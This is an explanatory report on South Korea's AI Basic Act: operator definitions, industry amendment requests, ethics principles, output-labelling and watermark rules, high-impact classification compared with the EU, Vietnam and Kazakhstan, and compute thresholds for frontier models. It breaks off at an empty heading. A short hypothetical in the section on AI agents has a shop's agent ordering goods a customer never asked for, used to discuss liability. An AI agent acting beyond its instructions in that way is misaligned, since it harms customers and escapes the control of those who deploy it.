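The bank can respond that a court would consider whether a loan is a service using high-impact AI only after finding that the bank is an operator, and that the mention of loans in the list would still matter for companies that sell screening tools. The ministry's guideline also helps the bank, because it excludes businesses that use AI internally to develop their own products or that offer customers only the results of AI. A loan decision could fit either description. But the guideline doesn't bind the courts, and the bank's reading fits poorly with an Act meant to protect people's rights.

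Even with a clearer definition, applicants might not be informed. Article 23 of the decree exempts businesses from the notice and labelling duties for AI they use only in their internal work. A bank that lost the argument about its status could still try to rely on this exemption, so the government would also need to narrow it.

Financial regulation is a better model for defining who has duties. Korea's 2021 guideline on AI in the financial sector covers firms that use AI, directly or indirectly, to provide financial services. It leaves out uses that don't affect customers, such as managing staff. The bank would clearly fall within it, because the test is whether the AI affects customers, not whether they receive it. The Financial Services Commission (2026), the financial regulator, introduced an updated version in June. But a guideline protects applicants less than a duty in the Act.

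### The business federation's request

Large companies have the opposite worry about in-house AI. On 29 October 2026, the Federation of Korean Industries announced that it had sent the science ministry 19 proposals for improving the Act. Its main concern, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026), was AI that companies build for their own staff and affiliates. The federation said the Act has no clear test for whether such a company is an operator. Because each affiliate is a separate legal entity, sharing a tool with one could count as providing AI to someone else.

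The federation asked the ministry to treat in-house AI differently from commercial services, unless it is high-impact. It also wanted sharing between affiliates to count as internal use if the affiliates meet security and management requirements.

The federation also proposes that if one company turns another's general office AI into a high-impact service, the company that changed the use should manage the risks. Developers would have to give deployers their plans for risk management, explanation and user protection. This would replace the rule that operators publish their high-impact measures, which the federation considers impractical because much of the content is sensitive technical information. The change would get deployers the documents they need, but it would make it harder for the public to check what operators do.

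The federation also wants a narrower definition of generative AI, so that tools producing only scores or probabilities don't trigger notice and labelling duties. For drug research, it asked for a list of uses that aren't high-impact and a single office that could give the health authorities' views. It urged the ministry to finish its notices on high-impact AI and the largest models. The ministry had published drafts in March and July but had issued neither notice, so companies didn't know what to prepare.

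Kang and the federation both criticize the word "provide", but for opposite reasons. Kang fears that it lets a bank escape duties it ought to have, while the federation fears that it could impose duties on a company whose AI stays within its corporate group. Both concerns are reasonable, because the Act doesn't settle whether using AI inside a company, or sharing it with an affiliate, counts as providing it.

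Their requests are more compatible than they look. The federation wants lighter treatment only for AI that isn't high-impact. Loan assessment is a listed high-impact field, though AI used for it must also have a significant effect to count as high-impact. Lawmakers could exempt ordinary in-house tools and still cover in-house AI that significantly affects people's rights, including those of the company's employees. They would also need to keep high-impact AI out of any exemption for affiliates. Otherwise, a financial group could build one credit model, share it among its companies and call that internal use.

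Such a rule would bring many banks, employers and hospitals under the Act, which the ministry has tried to avoid. To limit the burden, Sangchul Park suggests requiring organisations that use AI to disclose it to affected persons, but at first requiring impact assessments only from public bodies. In its action plan, the presidential council has already told the ministry to amend the Act to protect "affected persons" instead of "users", and to clarify the duties of developers, distributors and deployers. The bank's applicants need both changes, because a right to notice is of little use to them if no business has a duty to notify them.

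### When an AI agent causes harm

The AI Basic Act gives little guidance on who is responsible when an AI agent, acting on its own, causes harm. Suppose a shop's agent, running on a model bought from another company, orders goods that a customer never asked for. The shop is the deployer and the model's maker is the developer, and each has its own duties under the Act. If either breaches its duties, the ministry can order it to correct the problem or, in some cases, fine it. Neither an order nor a fine compensates the customer, who has to rely on the contract or on the general law of damages.

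Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the November seminar that the Act doesn't deal adequately with redress or with how developers and operating companies should share responsibility. An agent can take many steps quickly, so it may be hard to tell which one went wrong. According to ZDNet Korea, he wants to separate the roles of the companies that develop the model and those that assemble and run the service. He also wants them to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. Operators of high-impact AI already have to keep documents about their safety measures, but these don't necessarily record what an agent did.

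Responsibility is harder to divide when a model works at delivery but becomes faulty after further training or an update. If the shop retrained the model, it might count as a developer under the rule on significant modification. That would determine its duties under the Act, but not how much of the customer's loss it should pay.

Human approval is also difficult to arrange. A check after the agent finishes may come too late to prevent harm, while approving every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Jeong proposes deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval. For example, a shop might require approval for large refunds but not for answers about opening hours.

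Jeong also wants lawmakers to work out how existing damages law and insurance should apply to agents, and to study the costs and benefits before adding new duties. Record-keeping is a sensible place to start, because courts and insurers will need to know what an agent did no matter how lawmakers divide responsibility.

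## Trust as a legal aim: ethics rules, certification and labels on AI output

South Korea's AI Basic Act includes the "establishment of trust" in its full title and lists it as one of the law's purposes in Article 1, but doesn't define trust. The word could mean that people feel confident enough to use AI, or that AI systems are good enough to deserve their confidence. The two don't always go together, since people may rely on a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and refuse to use a well-tested diagnostic tool.

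The Korean text supports both meanings of trust. The Act's title uses *silloe*, the ordinary word for trust. The title of its chapter on ethics and transparency uses *silloeseong*, a quality of the system itself, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version translates as "trustworthiness". A government that wants its AI industry to grow has an interest in public confidence, whether or not the products have earned it. It is therefore useful to distinguish the Act's tools that improve AI systems from those that only affect how people see them.

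### Ethics principles and company committees

Article 27 gives the government a legal basis for AI ethics principles. Several ministries jointly published these principles on 21 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026) sets out three broad values and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The science ministry had already written ethics guidelines in 2020, which DLA Piper describes as standards for "human-centred AI".

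The principles have no legal force and no order of priority. If two of them conflict, the people involved have to find a balance that suits the case. A bank that fully explained its fraud checks, for example, would be more transparent but might also help fraudsters.

The reliability principle, whose Korean name is also *silloeseong*, is about systems that deserve trust. Under it, organisations should set a minimum level of performance that suits the AI's purpose, keep the system within its permitted authority and continue to check it in use. A system that affects someone's rights or safety needs a higher standard than a convenience feature. The principles also include safeguards against overconfidence in AI. Suppliers should check whether their designs encourage people to depend on it, and users should review its output before relying on it.

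The principles go further than the Act on transparency. The ministries' explanatory notes say that both users and affected persons should be able to know when AI is in use, while Article 31 of the Act protects only users. The principles also count anyone involved in developing or operating an AI system as a supplier, even if they don't provide it to others. They therefore cover a bank that builds its own loan model, although the Act's duties might not apply to it. But a loan applicant can't enforce the principles, and the ministries say their notes create no new duties.

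The principles may have more effect through other documents. Ethics standards and guidelines for particular fields are supposed to build on them, and the government plans to issue a self-assessment checklist.

Article 28 allows companies, universities and research institutes to set up their own ethics committees. According to ITIF, these committees can check whether the organisation follows the principles, look into human rights concerns and train staff. They are optional, and Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) notes that Korean law doesn't generally require companies to have an AI committee. An internal committee can catch problems before a product goes on sale. But it belongs to the organisation it reviews, so outsiders have little reason to rely on its approval unless it publishes its reasoning.

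### Testing and certification

Under Article 30, the science minister provides information and administrative help to businesses that have their AI tested or certified for safety and trustworthiness. The minister can also give small firms money towards meeting the standards.

Certification is the Act's most direct way to produce systems that deserve trust, because a company may have to fix faults before its product can pass. It can also give buyers good reason for confidence if they know what the certificate covers. But certification is largely voluntary, so companies with weak products can avoid it. A certificate can also go out of date when a developer updates its model.

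Buyers could confuse certification with two other procedures. One confirms that a product uses AI, which helps companies sell to public bodies. In the other, the ministry decides whether a system is high-impact. Lee Kwang-wook points out that these two procedures are separate. Neither tests how well the product works, so a company that advertised either one as official approval would mislead its customers.

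### The transparency duty in Article 31

Article 31 is stronger than the provisions on ethics and certification because it binds businesses and a breach can lead to a fine. It applies to developers and deployers that provide AI products or services directly to users. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) divides the duty into three parts.

| Part of Article 31 | When it applies | What users must learn | Is an invisible mark enough? |
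|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice (paragraph 1) | A product or service uses high-impact or generative AI | The service runs on such AI | No, it requires a notice |
| Marking of output (paragraph 2) | A service provides output from generative AI | Generative AI made the output | Only with at least one notice in words or sound |
| Clearer marking of realistic fakes (paragraph 3) | An AI system produces sound, images or video that people could mistake for reality | An AI system made the output | No, except for artistic or creative works |

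A business can give advance notice in its contract or terms of service, on the screen, or on a sign where it provides the service. The first option is weak because many customers never read the terms. The ministry's guidelines partly make up for this by explaining how services should also mark their output. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* records that the ministry released a revised version of the guidelines on 27 January 2026, five days after the Act took effect.

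The guidelines are less strict for output that stays inside a service. A chatbot can show a notice at the start of the conversation or keep a logo on the screen. A game can identify an AI character in its name or first line of dialogue. A writing assistant needs a logo in its interface and a notice before use, but it doesn't have to label each paragraph it drafts.

Once a user downloads or shares AI output, the business must mark the output itself, even if the service has already told the user that it uses AI. For a document, the mark can go in the header or the metadata. An ordinary AI video can carry a notice at the beginning, but a realistic fake normally needs a visible mark throughout. An audio recording needs only a short statement at the start, so someone who hears a clip from the middle will miss it.

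A business doesn't have to tell people about AI when its use is obvious or when the business uses it only for internal work. The draft decree also let the minister add exceptions by notice, according to ITIF. Whether AI use is obvious depends on the audience. An adult may recognise a cartoon robot as AI while a child may not, and someone hearing a natural voice on the phone may not realise it is AI. Under the decree, businesses must consider the age, physical abilities and social circumstances of their main users when dealing with realistic fakes.

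Paragraph 3 sets more flexible rules for artistic and creative works. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that a business can present the notice in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film could, for instance, carry it in the credits. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* overlooks the Act's exception for art when it reports that realistic fakes need clear marking "without exception".

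### Visible and machine-readable marks

For ordinary generated output, a business can choose between a mark that people can see or hear and one that only software can read. Machine-readable marks include metadata and digital watermarks, which are patterns hidden in an image or sound. Many businesses prefer machine-readable marks because a visible logo can ruin a picture that a customer wants to print or publish.

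The draft decree of September 2025 allowed labels that either humans or machines could recognise. The ministry indicated that an invisible watermark could be enough, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. The final decree also requires a business that chooses a machine-readable mark to tell the user at least once, in text, speech or a similar form, that AI made the output. For downloads, the guidelines place this notice at the time of download.

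The extra notice is necessary because users cannot see metadata. Without the notice, a business could comply with a duty to inform users by adding only a hidden mark, which they would not see. The hidden mark stays with the file unless someone removes it, so a social media platform or a journalist with the right software can later identify the image as AI-generated.

The combination still doesn't inform everyone who sees the output. Suppose a user downloads a generated picture of a beach and sends it to a friend. The user saw the notice, but the friend sees only the picture and would need software to find the mark. Both would have seen a visible logo. This is a good reason for the ministry to insist on visible or audible marks for realistic fakes, which do the most harm when they reach people who don't know where they came from.

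*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports complaints from businesses that the extra notice makes invisible marks hard to use in practice. This seems overstated for downloads, where one line of text beside the button should be enough. The complaint is stronger for services that send files automatically to other software, because no one may be there to read the notice.

### Hard cases and the bills to amend the duty

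The marking duty could cover even colour correction. If a photo app uses generative AI to brighten a family picture, the result is arguably generative AI output, so the app would have to mark it even though the picture still shows what happened. People who see too many labels of this kind could start to ignore them.

Kim Woo-young, a ruling-party member of the National Assembly, introduced a bill with 16 colleagues on 8 July 2026. As 안 reports, it would remove the marking duty where AI only helps with simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background. Exempting colour correction is sensible, but exempting generated backgrounds is riskier, because a new background can change the meaning of a picture, for example by placing a politician in front of a burning building. A better test would be whether the edit could mislead someone about what happened. At a minimum, the exemption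 shouldn't apply to realistic fakes.

A film company usually has no duty to label a film with a generated background. Shin & Kim give the example of software that makes actors look younger. The developer of the technology and the company that offers it to film-makers are both AI business operators. The film company is only a user, and the streaming platform that shows the film has no duty either. Someone who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora and posts it on YouTube is also only a user, with no duty to label it. The seller of the tool has to mark what it delivers to the film company, but the audience may never see that mark.

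The exception for art therefore mainly helps businesses that supply AI-made works directly to the public. Most film-makers don't need it, because the duty doesn't cover them. Shin & Kim caution that whether the duty applies can depend on a company's role and the structure of its business.

Deployers that rely on someone else's model may be unable to build a watermark into its output. A small company that sells greeting cards made with another firm's image model, for example, can still put a visible label on each card and may be able to add metadata to the finished file. But a lawyer quoted by 조 argued that it would be more efficient to give the marking duty to the model's developer, which has the technical means to embed invisible marks.

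Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition member, proposed a division of this kind on 26 July. Under his bill, developers would mark output in a machine-readable way, and deployers would mark it so that users can recognise it. Each business would have a job it can do, but the greeting-card company could no longer choose to rely on an invisible mark and a single notice, as it can now. The bill would work less well for open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computers may be able to switch the marking off.

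Neither bill had become law as of the latest reports. On 7 August, seven of the nine recent bills to amend the Act were with the Assembly's science and ICT committee, and the other two were in a public notice period. On 28 September, the committee was still examining the proposal to divide the duty between developers and deployers.

Neither proposal deals with a user who deletes the mark. The business meets its duty by delivering a properly marked file, and Shin & Kim find no basis in the Act for penalising people who remove a mark while distributing the content, unless they are AI business operators. The ethics principles tell users not to bypass safety features, which arguably include watermarks, but they aren't binding. A separate bill would amend the law on information networks to make publishers of advertisements label AI content. That would cover fake endorsements, for example, but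 not a private person who crops out a logo. Someone who uses an unmarked fake for fraud or to influence an election may still break other laws.

### Do labels make people's trust more accurate?

Labels could help people judge when to trust AI output, but they don't make an AI system any safer or more reliable. The ministry calls watermarks a "minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes and part of a global trend. In the EU, for example, duties to disclose chatbots and mark AI output have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Lee Kwang-wook.

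ITIF wants the Assembly to repeal the labeling requirement. It argues that people who intend to deceive will remove the labels, and that labels do nothing about the underlying harms, such as disinformation and the theft of creative work. It also warns that Korean users will see labels on some services but not on content from foreign platforms outside the law's reach, and may conclude that anything unlabeled is real.

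The concern about false security is the most serious, and it applies inside Korea too. Film companies and ordinary users can publish AI content without a label, so a missing label is very little evidence that a picture is genuine. But the concern rests on a prediction that people will trust unlabelled content more, and ITIF reports no experiment to support it. The ministry's statement likewise offers no evidence that labels reduce deception. A useful experiment would measure belief in unlabelled fakes as well as labelled ones, because labels could make people more careful about labelled content and less careful about everything else.

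ITIF recommends replacing mandatory labels with voluntary records of where content comes from, for human work as well as AI output. Cryptography protects these records against tampering, so a newspaper could use them to prove that a photograph is its own. People can strip the records from a file, just as they can strip a label, but an honest publisher has a reason to keep them, while someone spreading a fake has a reason to remove a label. Korea could promote these records and still keep visible marks on realistic fakes, where the case for a label is strongest.

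## How an AI system comes to count as high-impact

The AI Basic Act sets extra duties for high-impact AI, such as explaining results and arranging human oversight, so an AI business operator has to work out which of its systems qualify. A system is high-impact if its use falls in a field on the Act's list and it is capable of significantly affecting someone's life, safety or basic rights. A program that orders stationery for a waterworks is unlikely to meet the second condition, while a household robot that could injure a child might meet it easily. However, no field on the list clearly covers household robots.

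### The listed fields

Article 2 names ten fields and lets the government add others by decree. The table follows the translation by CSET.

| Field | What the entry covers |
|---|---|
| Energy | Supplying energy |
| Drinking water | Producing drinking water |
| Health care | Setting up and running the system for providing and using care |
| Medical devices | Developing and using them, including digital devices |
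| Nuclear | Managing and operating nuclear materials and facilities safely |
| Biometrics | Analysing faces, fingerprints and similar data for criminal investigations or arrests |
| Individual rights | Judgments or evaluations with a significant effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan assessments |
| Transport | The main operation and management of vehicles, facilities and traffic systems |
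| Public decisions | Decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking eligibility or setting charges for services |
| Schools | Assessing pupils, from early childhood to secondary education |

Most of these entries are narrower than their names suggest. The biometrics entry doesn't cover a face scanner at an office door, and the schools entry doesn't cover universities. The entry on individual rights is much broader, because the words "such as" make hiring and loans only examples. It also requires a significant effect, so the two parts of the test are nearly the same for a hiring tool.

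### How serious the effect must be

English translations of the second condition differ on how likely the effect must be. In CSET's version, the system must "have the potential" to affect people significantly. In *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a note by the law firm BKL, the wording is "is likely to", which taken literally would exclude many more systems.

The Future of Privacy Forum's translation of the Korean text covers AI that may have a significant impact on people's lives, safety and rights "or pose a risk to" them. CSET's wording leaves out the second alternative. Choi Kyoungjin, a law professor at Gachon University, argues that the definition confuses high impact with high risk. In Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls it the Act's leading example of unclear regulation, which he considers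 worse than strict regulation. His criticism is fair, because if any risk were enough, the second condition would exclude very little AI in a hospital or on a railway.

The enforcement decree narrows the question somewhat. In the version that the science ministry's guideline on impact assessments reproduces, the minister must consider five things:

- whether the AI's use falls in a listed field
- the effect, severity and frequency of possible risks to life, safety and basic rights, and the particular features of the field
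- the result of the operator's own review
- the advice of an expert committee, if the minister has asked for it
- any other matters that the minister sets by notice

According to Chambers (2025), an earlier draft already included the field, the seriousness and frequency of the risks, and the features of the field. The decree does not weight these factors or set a threshold, so a rare but fatal fault and a common but minor one could both count as high-impact, or neither could.

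On the day the Act took effect, the ministry released a separate guideline with criteria and examples for identifying high-impact AI, and it revised the guideline a week later (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*, 2026).

### Classifying a hiring tool under Article 33

Suppose a software company sells an employer a tool that reads job applications and scores each applicant. A recruiter at the employer sees the scores and decides whom to interview. The software company is the AI business operator, the employer is a user and the applicants are affected persons.

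Under Article 33, the seller must check whether the tool is high-impact before providing it. The field is easy to establish because the Act names hiring. The effect is also easy to describe, since a low score could keep someone from getting a job. The ministry's guideline on impact assessments gives a similar example, in which a biased hiring system keeps out applicants from a particular background, restricting their freedom to choose an occupation. The seller's best counterargument is that the recruiter makes the decision, not the tool.

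If the seller accepts that the tool is high-impact, it can start carrying out the duties without contacting the ministry. The ministry's guideline on operators' duties confirms that asking for an official decision is optional. A seller that is unsure can send the ministry a request form with a description of the product, an outline of the training data, and material showing how the system works and what results it gives.

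The ministry has 30 days to reply and can extend this once by up to 30 days if the product is complex or important. A seller that disagrees with the answer has 10 days to ask for a second review. The ministry must then reply within another 30 days, and it must consult the expert committee, which is optional in the first review. The process could take about 100 days, which is a long time for a start-up waiting to launch its first product. The decree's article on the procedure has no rule about whether the seller can offer the product in the meantime.

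Only an operator can make this request. A rejected applicant who suspects that the tool is high-impact can't use Article 33 to find out, and neither can an employer that is only a user. Article 33 also doesn't require the seller to file its own conclusion with the ministry, so a seller that wrongly decides its tool is not high-impact may go unnoticed until someone complains.

### The seller's duties under Article 34

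If the tool is high-impact, Article 34 requires the seller to:

- prepare and follow a plan for managing risks
- prepare and follow a plan for explaining results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as this is technically possible
- protect users
- have people oversee the system
- keep documents that show what it has done
- take any further safety measures that the president's AI council decides on

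A seller that builds the tool on another company's general-purpose model can't rely on that company's measures, because the guideline on operators' duties treats turning a general model into a high-impact system as a major change.

The decree also requires the seller to keep its records for five years and to publish the main points of its plans, except for trade secrets, at its offices or on its website. The seller must also publish the name and contact details of the person who oversees the tool. The minister can set out more detailed measures in a notice, but under Article 34 can only recommend that operators follow them.

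The guideline on operators' duties gives companies a fair amount of freedom in how they organise the work. Existing staff can manage the risks, although the guideline recommends that they be independent of the development team. Human oversight doesn't require watching the system around the clock. The seller can explain important results in detail and give only a general description of how the system produces minor ones.

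The guideline includes a completed set of documents for an invented hiring system called AI-Career. This system goes further than the tool described here, because it reviews applications, analyses video interviews and makes the final decision itself. Its documents still show what compliance might look like:

- **Checks on results.** The company compares results by sex, age and other characteristics every month. If the gap between groups exceeds a set limit, people review all the results for the affected group.
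- **Uncertain scores.** If the system's confidence in a result is below 0.80, the employer sees a warning.
- **Objections.** Employers and applicants can ask for an explanation or a fresh review, and a human expert handles the review.
- **Training data.** The company discloses that it trained the video and speech models on 20,000 recorded interviews, and that 65% of the people in the data were men.

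The last item shows why an outline of the training data is useful. An employer that learned this figure could ask how well the system assesses women before relying on it.

The example also has weaknesses that a real company shouldn't copy. It scores each risk from one to five for severity and again for likelihood, adds the two scores, and calls a total of five or six "low risk". Large-scale discrimination gets the highest severity score, but if it has never happened before, the total is only six, so a company using this method could treat a potentially disastrous risk as a minor one. The documents also include an instruction for employers not to reject anyone on the AI's result alone, even though the system is supposed to make the final decision automatically.

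### The impact assessment under Article 35

Under Article 35, the seller should try to assess the tool's effects on people's basic rights before providing it. The seller can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The ministry recommends a new assessment if the tool's main functions or the people it affects change significantly.

The guideline on impact assessments divides the main work into several steps. For the hiring tool, the seller would first identify who could be affected. Under the guideline, this includes both applicants and people affected indirectly, such as their families. The seller would then describe how the tool collects and analyses data, reaches a score and learns from feedback.

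Next, the seller would write scenarios in which these processes cause harm. For example, the tool might learn from an employer's past decisions to score people with career breaks lower. Because more women than men take breaks to care for children, the tool could disadvantage women without using data on sex. The seller would link this scenario to the right to equality and the freedom to choose an occupation, judge how likely it is, and plan a remedy. One remedy would be to remove career breaks from the score and test whether the gap between women's and men's scores disappears.

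The guideline encourages companies to think broadly about possible scenarios, including unlikely ones, before judging how realistic each one is. This order is sensible because a company that starts by asking what is likely may never consider a harm it hasn't seen before. Companies can also reuse relevant parts of assessments they have done under EU law or international standards.

The main incentive to do an assessment comes from the state, because public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to products that have had one. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this use of public purchasing as relatively new. It could work well for a company that sells hiring software to ministries, but it gives little encouragement to one that sells only to private employers. Applicants to private companies therefore depend on the seller's goodwill or on customers who insist on an assessment.

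### Four harder cases

At the November seminar in Seoul, Kang Ji-won, the lawyer who raised the bank's case, also listed several uses of AI that companies find hard to classify. According to ZDNet Korea, he wanted the law to define the covered tasks more precisely so that companies could predict which uses are high-impact, but he didn't argue that all the uses he listed should be.

**Insurance pricing.** The Act doesn't mention insurance, but setting a premium involves evaluating a person and affects what they have to pay. This makes it similar to a loan assessment, and the words "such as" leave room to include it. The case for counting it as high-impact is strongest for health insurance that someone may be unable to afford after a price rise, and weak for a small difference in the price of travel insurance. An insurer could use the same model for both, and it could count as high-impact only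 when used for health insurance.

An automated share-trading program probably falls outside the list of high-impact fields unless it also evaluates the customer, for instance by deciding how much risk that person can take. It mainly evaluates shares, unlike hiring and loan assessments, which evaluate people. A trading program can lose a customer's savings within minutes, and the guideline on impact assessments mentions an AI that misreads a brief market movement and sells off assets as a possible threat to property rights. But that guideline encourages assessments for all kinds of AI, so the example doesn't make trading a listed field.

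**Allocating tasks at work.** The Act names hiring but no other personnel decisions. A program that divides customer emails evenly among staff has little effect on anyone's rights. But if a delivery platform's program stops offering jobs to riders with low ratings, they could lose their income. The guideline on impact assessments gives a similar example of a platform's AI that uses past ratings or performance to classify workers as unsuitable. The effect is much like that of rejecting a job applicant, so the law should treat the two alike.

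The seller's counterargument for the hiring tool is that a person makes the final decision. Kang said that a human decision doesn't settle whether a system is high-impact, because one must still check how much the AI's evaluation influenced the result. The Act's wording supports him, since it covers "judgments or evaluations" and a score is an evaluation. Article 34 also requires human oversight of high-impact AI, a duty that would lose much of its purpose if having a person involved were enough to take a system out of the category.

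The seller can reply that supervising a system is different from making each decision. A careful recruiter may correct bad scores, which makes serious harm less likely, and the decree requires the minister to consider severity and frequency. This argument is good if the recruiter reads every application, but it fails if 500 people apply and the recruiter only looks at the 20 with the highest scores, because the tool has in effect rejected the other 480. The seller should therefore find out how employers use the scores and record the answer in its review.

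Kang also reported that companies are considering a "medium-risk" category for services that may not be high-impact but could still harm consumers. A seller that remains unsure could sensibly use such a category or follow the Article 34 duties anyway. A bank that built the hiring or loan tool for itself would also need to determine whether it is an AI business operator.

### The EU's high-risk list

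The EU AI Act uses a longer and more specific list. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or is itself such a product, provided that EU law requires an outside body to check the product. It can also be high-risk if its intended use is on a separate list of specified uses in areas including education, employment, essential services and policing.

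| System | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring job applicants | Named field; the effect depends partly on how recruiters use the score | High-risk |
| Insurance pricing | Unclear | High-risk for people's life and health insurance |
| Automated share trading | Probably not high-impact | Not listed |
| Allocating tasks at work | Unclear; most likely if workers could lose income | High-risk if it relies on behaviour or personal traits |

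The EU also exempts some listed systems that play only a minor part in a decision. A system can avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and, for example, does only a narrow or preparatory task. But this exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate their characteristics or predict their behaviour. A tool that scores job applicants profiles them, so its seller can't avoid the category by arguing that a recruiter makes the final decision.

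This makes the EU's classification more predictable for the hiring tool, but the resulting duties have been slower to take effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Prabhakar and colleagues record that Regulation 2026/1744 revised the schedule for several high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed delaying the duties for listed uses until December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028 at the latest. In Korea, Article 34 has applied since January 2026, although the classification is less certain.

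### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, divides AI systems into three risk levels. A high-risk system could significantly harm people's lives, health or lawful rights, the public interest or national security. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

Like a Korean operator, a Vietnamese provider reviews its own system, choosing the risk level before the system goes into use. It must also notify the science ministry if the level is medium or high, which gives the ministry a record that Korea's Article 33 doesn't provide. The law also allows the prime minister to issue a list of high-risk systems, which could make the broad definition easier to apply. Systems already in use when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education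 and finance.

Kazakhstan's law, in force since January 2026, also has three levels of risk, and it separately classifies systems by their degree of autonomy. Its high-risk level is based mainly on what would happen if a system failed or stopped working, such as an emergency or serious damage to security or the economy. This suits a system that controls a power grid much better than it suits the hiring tool, which can discriminate against applicants while working exactly as its maker intended. The law's separate rules on informing people about automated decisions may therefore matter more to job applicants than its risk levels.

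### Is an open-ended test a good idea?

Supporters of a "significant impact" test can argue that lawmakers don't know what companies will build next. Financial News reports that the Korean Act has no provisions for "physical AI", such as robots, largely because its drafters didn't anticipate it. A list of named products would similarly miss new ones every few years. Broad wording also makes the law harder to avoid. If the law covered only "recruitment software", a company could sell the same scoring tool as "workforce analytics" and claim that the law didn't apply.

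The Korean Act can be extended to new harms in two ways. The government can add a field by decree, without a vote in the National Assembly, and the entry on individual rights can cover new kinds of evaluation without an amendment. For example, that entry could cover a delivery platform that stops offering work to low-rated riders.

Opponents can reply that "significant" depends on who is judging. An insurer may think a 10% premium increase is minor, while a retired customer on a small pension may have to give up the insurance. The test doesn't specify whether to consider the average customer or the one who suffers most, or how to compare a serious effect on a few people with a small effect on a million. Two officials could apply the decree's factors honestly to the same system and disagree.

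Timing makes this worse because the seller has to classify the tool before anyone has used it, while the ministry or a court may review that classification after a scandal, when the harm seems obvious. A seller can reduce this risk by asking for confirmation, but the answer is only as reliable as the information the seller supplied, and the product may soon change.

Opponents are right about the uncertainty, but a closed list would leave out people such as the delivery riders, who may need protection just as much as job applicants do. A better solution would be to keep the open wording and make the common cases more certain. Korea could presume that AI used to evaluate job applicants or borrowers is high-impact unless the operator shows otherwise. Similarly, the EU requires a provider that relies on the exception for minor tasks to document its reasons.

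The ministry could also publish its answers to requests for confirmation, without naming the companies or revealing trade secrets. Article 33 already allows it to issue guidelines with criteria and examples. Real decisions would be more useful than invented examples because they would show companies how the ministry decides borderline cases.

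## Safety duties for the largest AI models

The high-impact test depends on what an AI system is used for, which is hard to specify for a general-purpose model. The same model might write job applications, score them for employers and look for weaknesses in computer networks. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act therefore imposes safety duties on developers of the largest models, whatever their use. It identifies these models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

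Training compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, because models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more, including more harmful things. Developers also know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high compute threshold exempts small firms.

Lee points out that the enforcement decree introduced the term "high-performance" AI for these systems. A system that is both high-performance and high-impact falls under two sets of duties.

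### The three conditions

BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) sets out the conditions in the decree. An AI system is covered only if it meets all three:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and basic rights

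According to Chambers, the draft decree of September 2025 set only the compute figure and left the other criteria to a ministerial notice. The ministry chose the figure partly because the United States had used it.

Only the first condition is precise. A developer can count its operations, but it can't look up whether its technology is still "the most advanced" a year after release. Because a system must meet all three conditions, the second and third can only narrow the category, so a dangerous model that used less compute than the first condition requires stays outside it.

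Japan's ABCI 3.0 supercomputer has a stated peak of 6.22 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. At that speed, it would take about 186 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs operate below peak speed and would take longer. Some accounts of the Korean law, including Lee's, mistakenly give the threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second instead of 10²⁶ operations in total, a speed about 16 million times ABCI 3.0's peak.

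### Estimating a model's compute

The usual estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

| Invented model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Reaches Korea's 10²⁶? |
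|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 400 billion | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Dense, more data | 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Sparse, 2 trillion parameters in total | 100 billion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | No |

A model with 400 billion parameters reaches the line at about 41.7 trillion tokens.

The third row shows the most common mistake with this formula. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the estimate should count only those. Multiplying by all 2 trillion would give 3.6 × 10²⁶, which is 20 times too high and on the wrong side of the threshold. An advertised parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a sparse model is covered.

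The formula also leaves out compute used after the main training run. Developers now have models attempt many problems and then train them further on the results, and both steps use compute. If the first model in the table used another 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP this way, about 39% of its original training compute, it would reach the threshold.

The ministry's draft notice on Article 32 counts any computation related to training, including fine-tuning and data preparation. But a developer can leave out computation that made "no substantial contribution" to the model's abilities, and BSA complains that the draft doesn't define that phrase. An abandoned training run could probably be left out. Millions of failed practice attempts are a less clear case, because the model may have learned something from them.

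### What a covered developer must do

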